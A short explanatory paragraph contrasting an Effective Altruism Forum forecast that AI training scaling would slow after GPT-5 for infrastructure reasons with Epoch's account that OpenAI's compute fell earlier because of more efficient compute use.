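A forecast can correctly predict a slowdown but get the cause wrong. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that land rules, energy supply and construction times would hold back growth after GPT-5 unless that model proved useful for research. OpenAI's training compute fell earlier, with GPT-5 itself. According to Epoch, it fell because OpenAI had found a better way to use compute, which estimates of power or building times would not have revealed.
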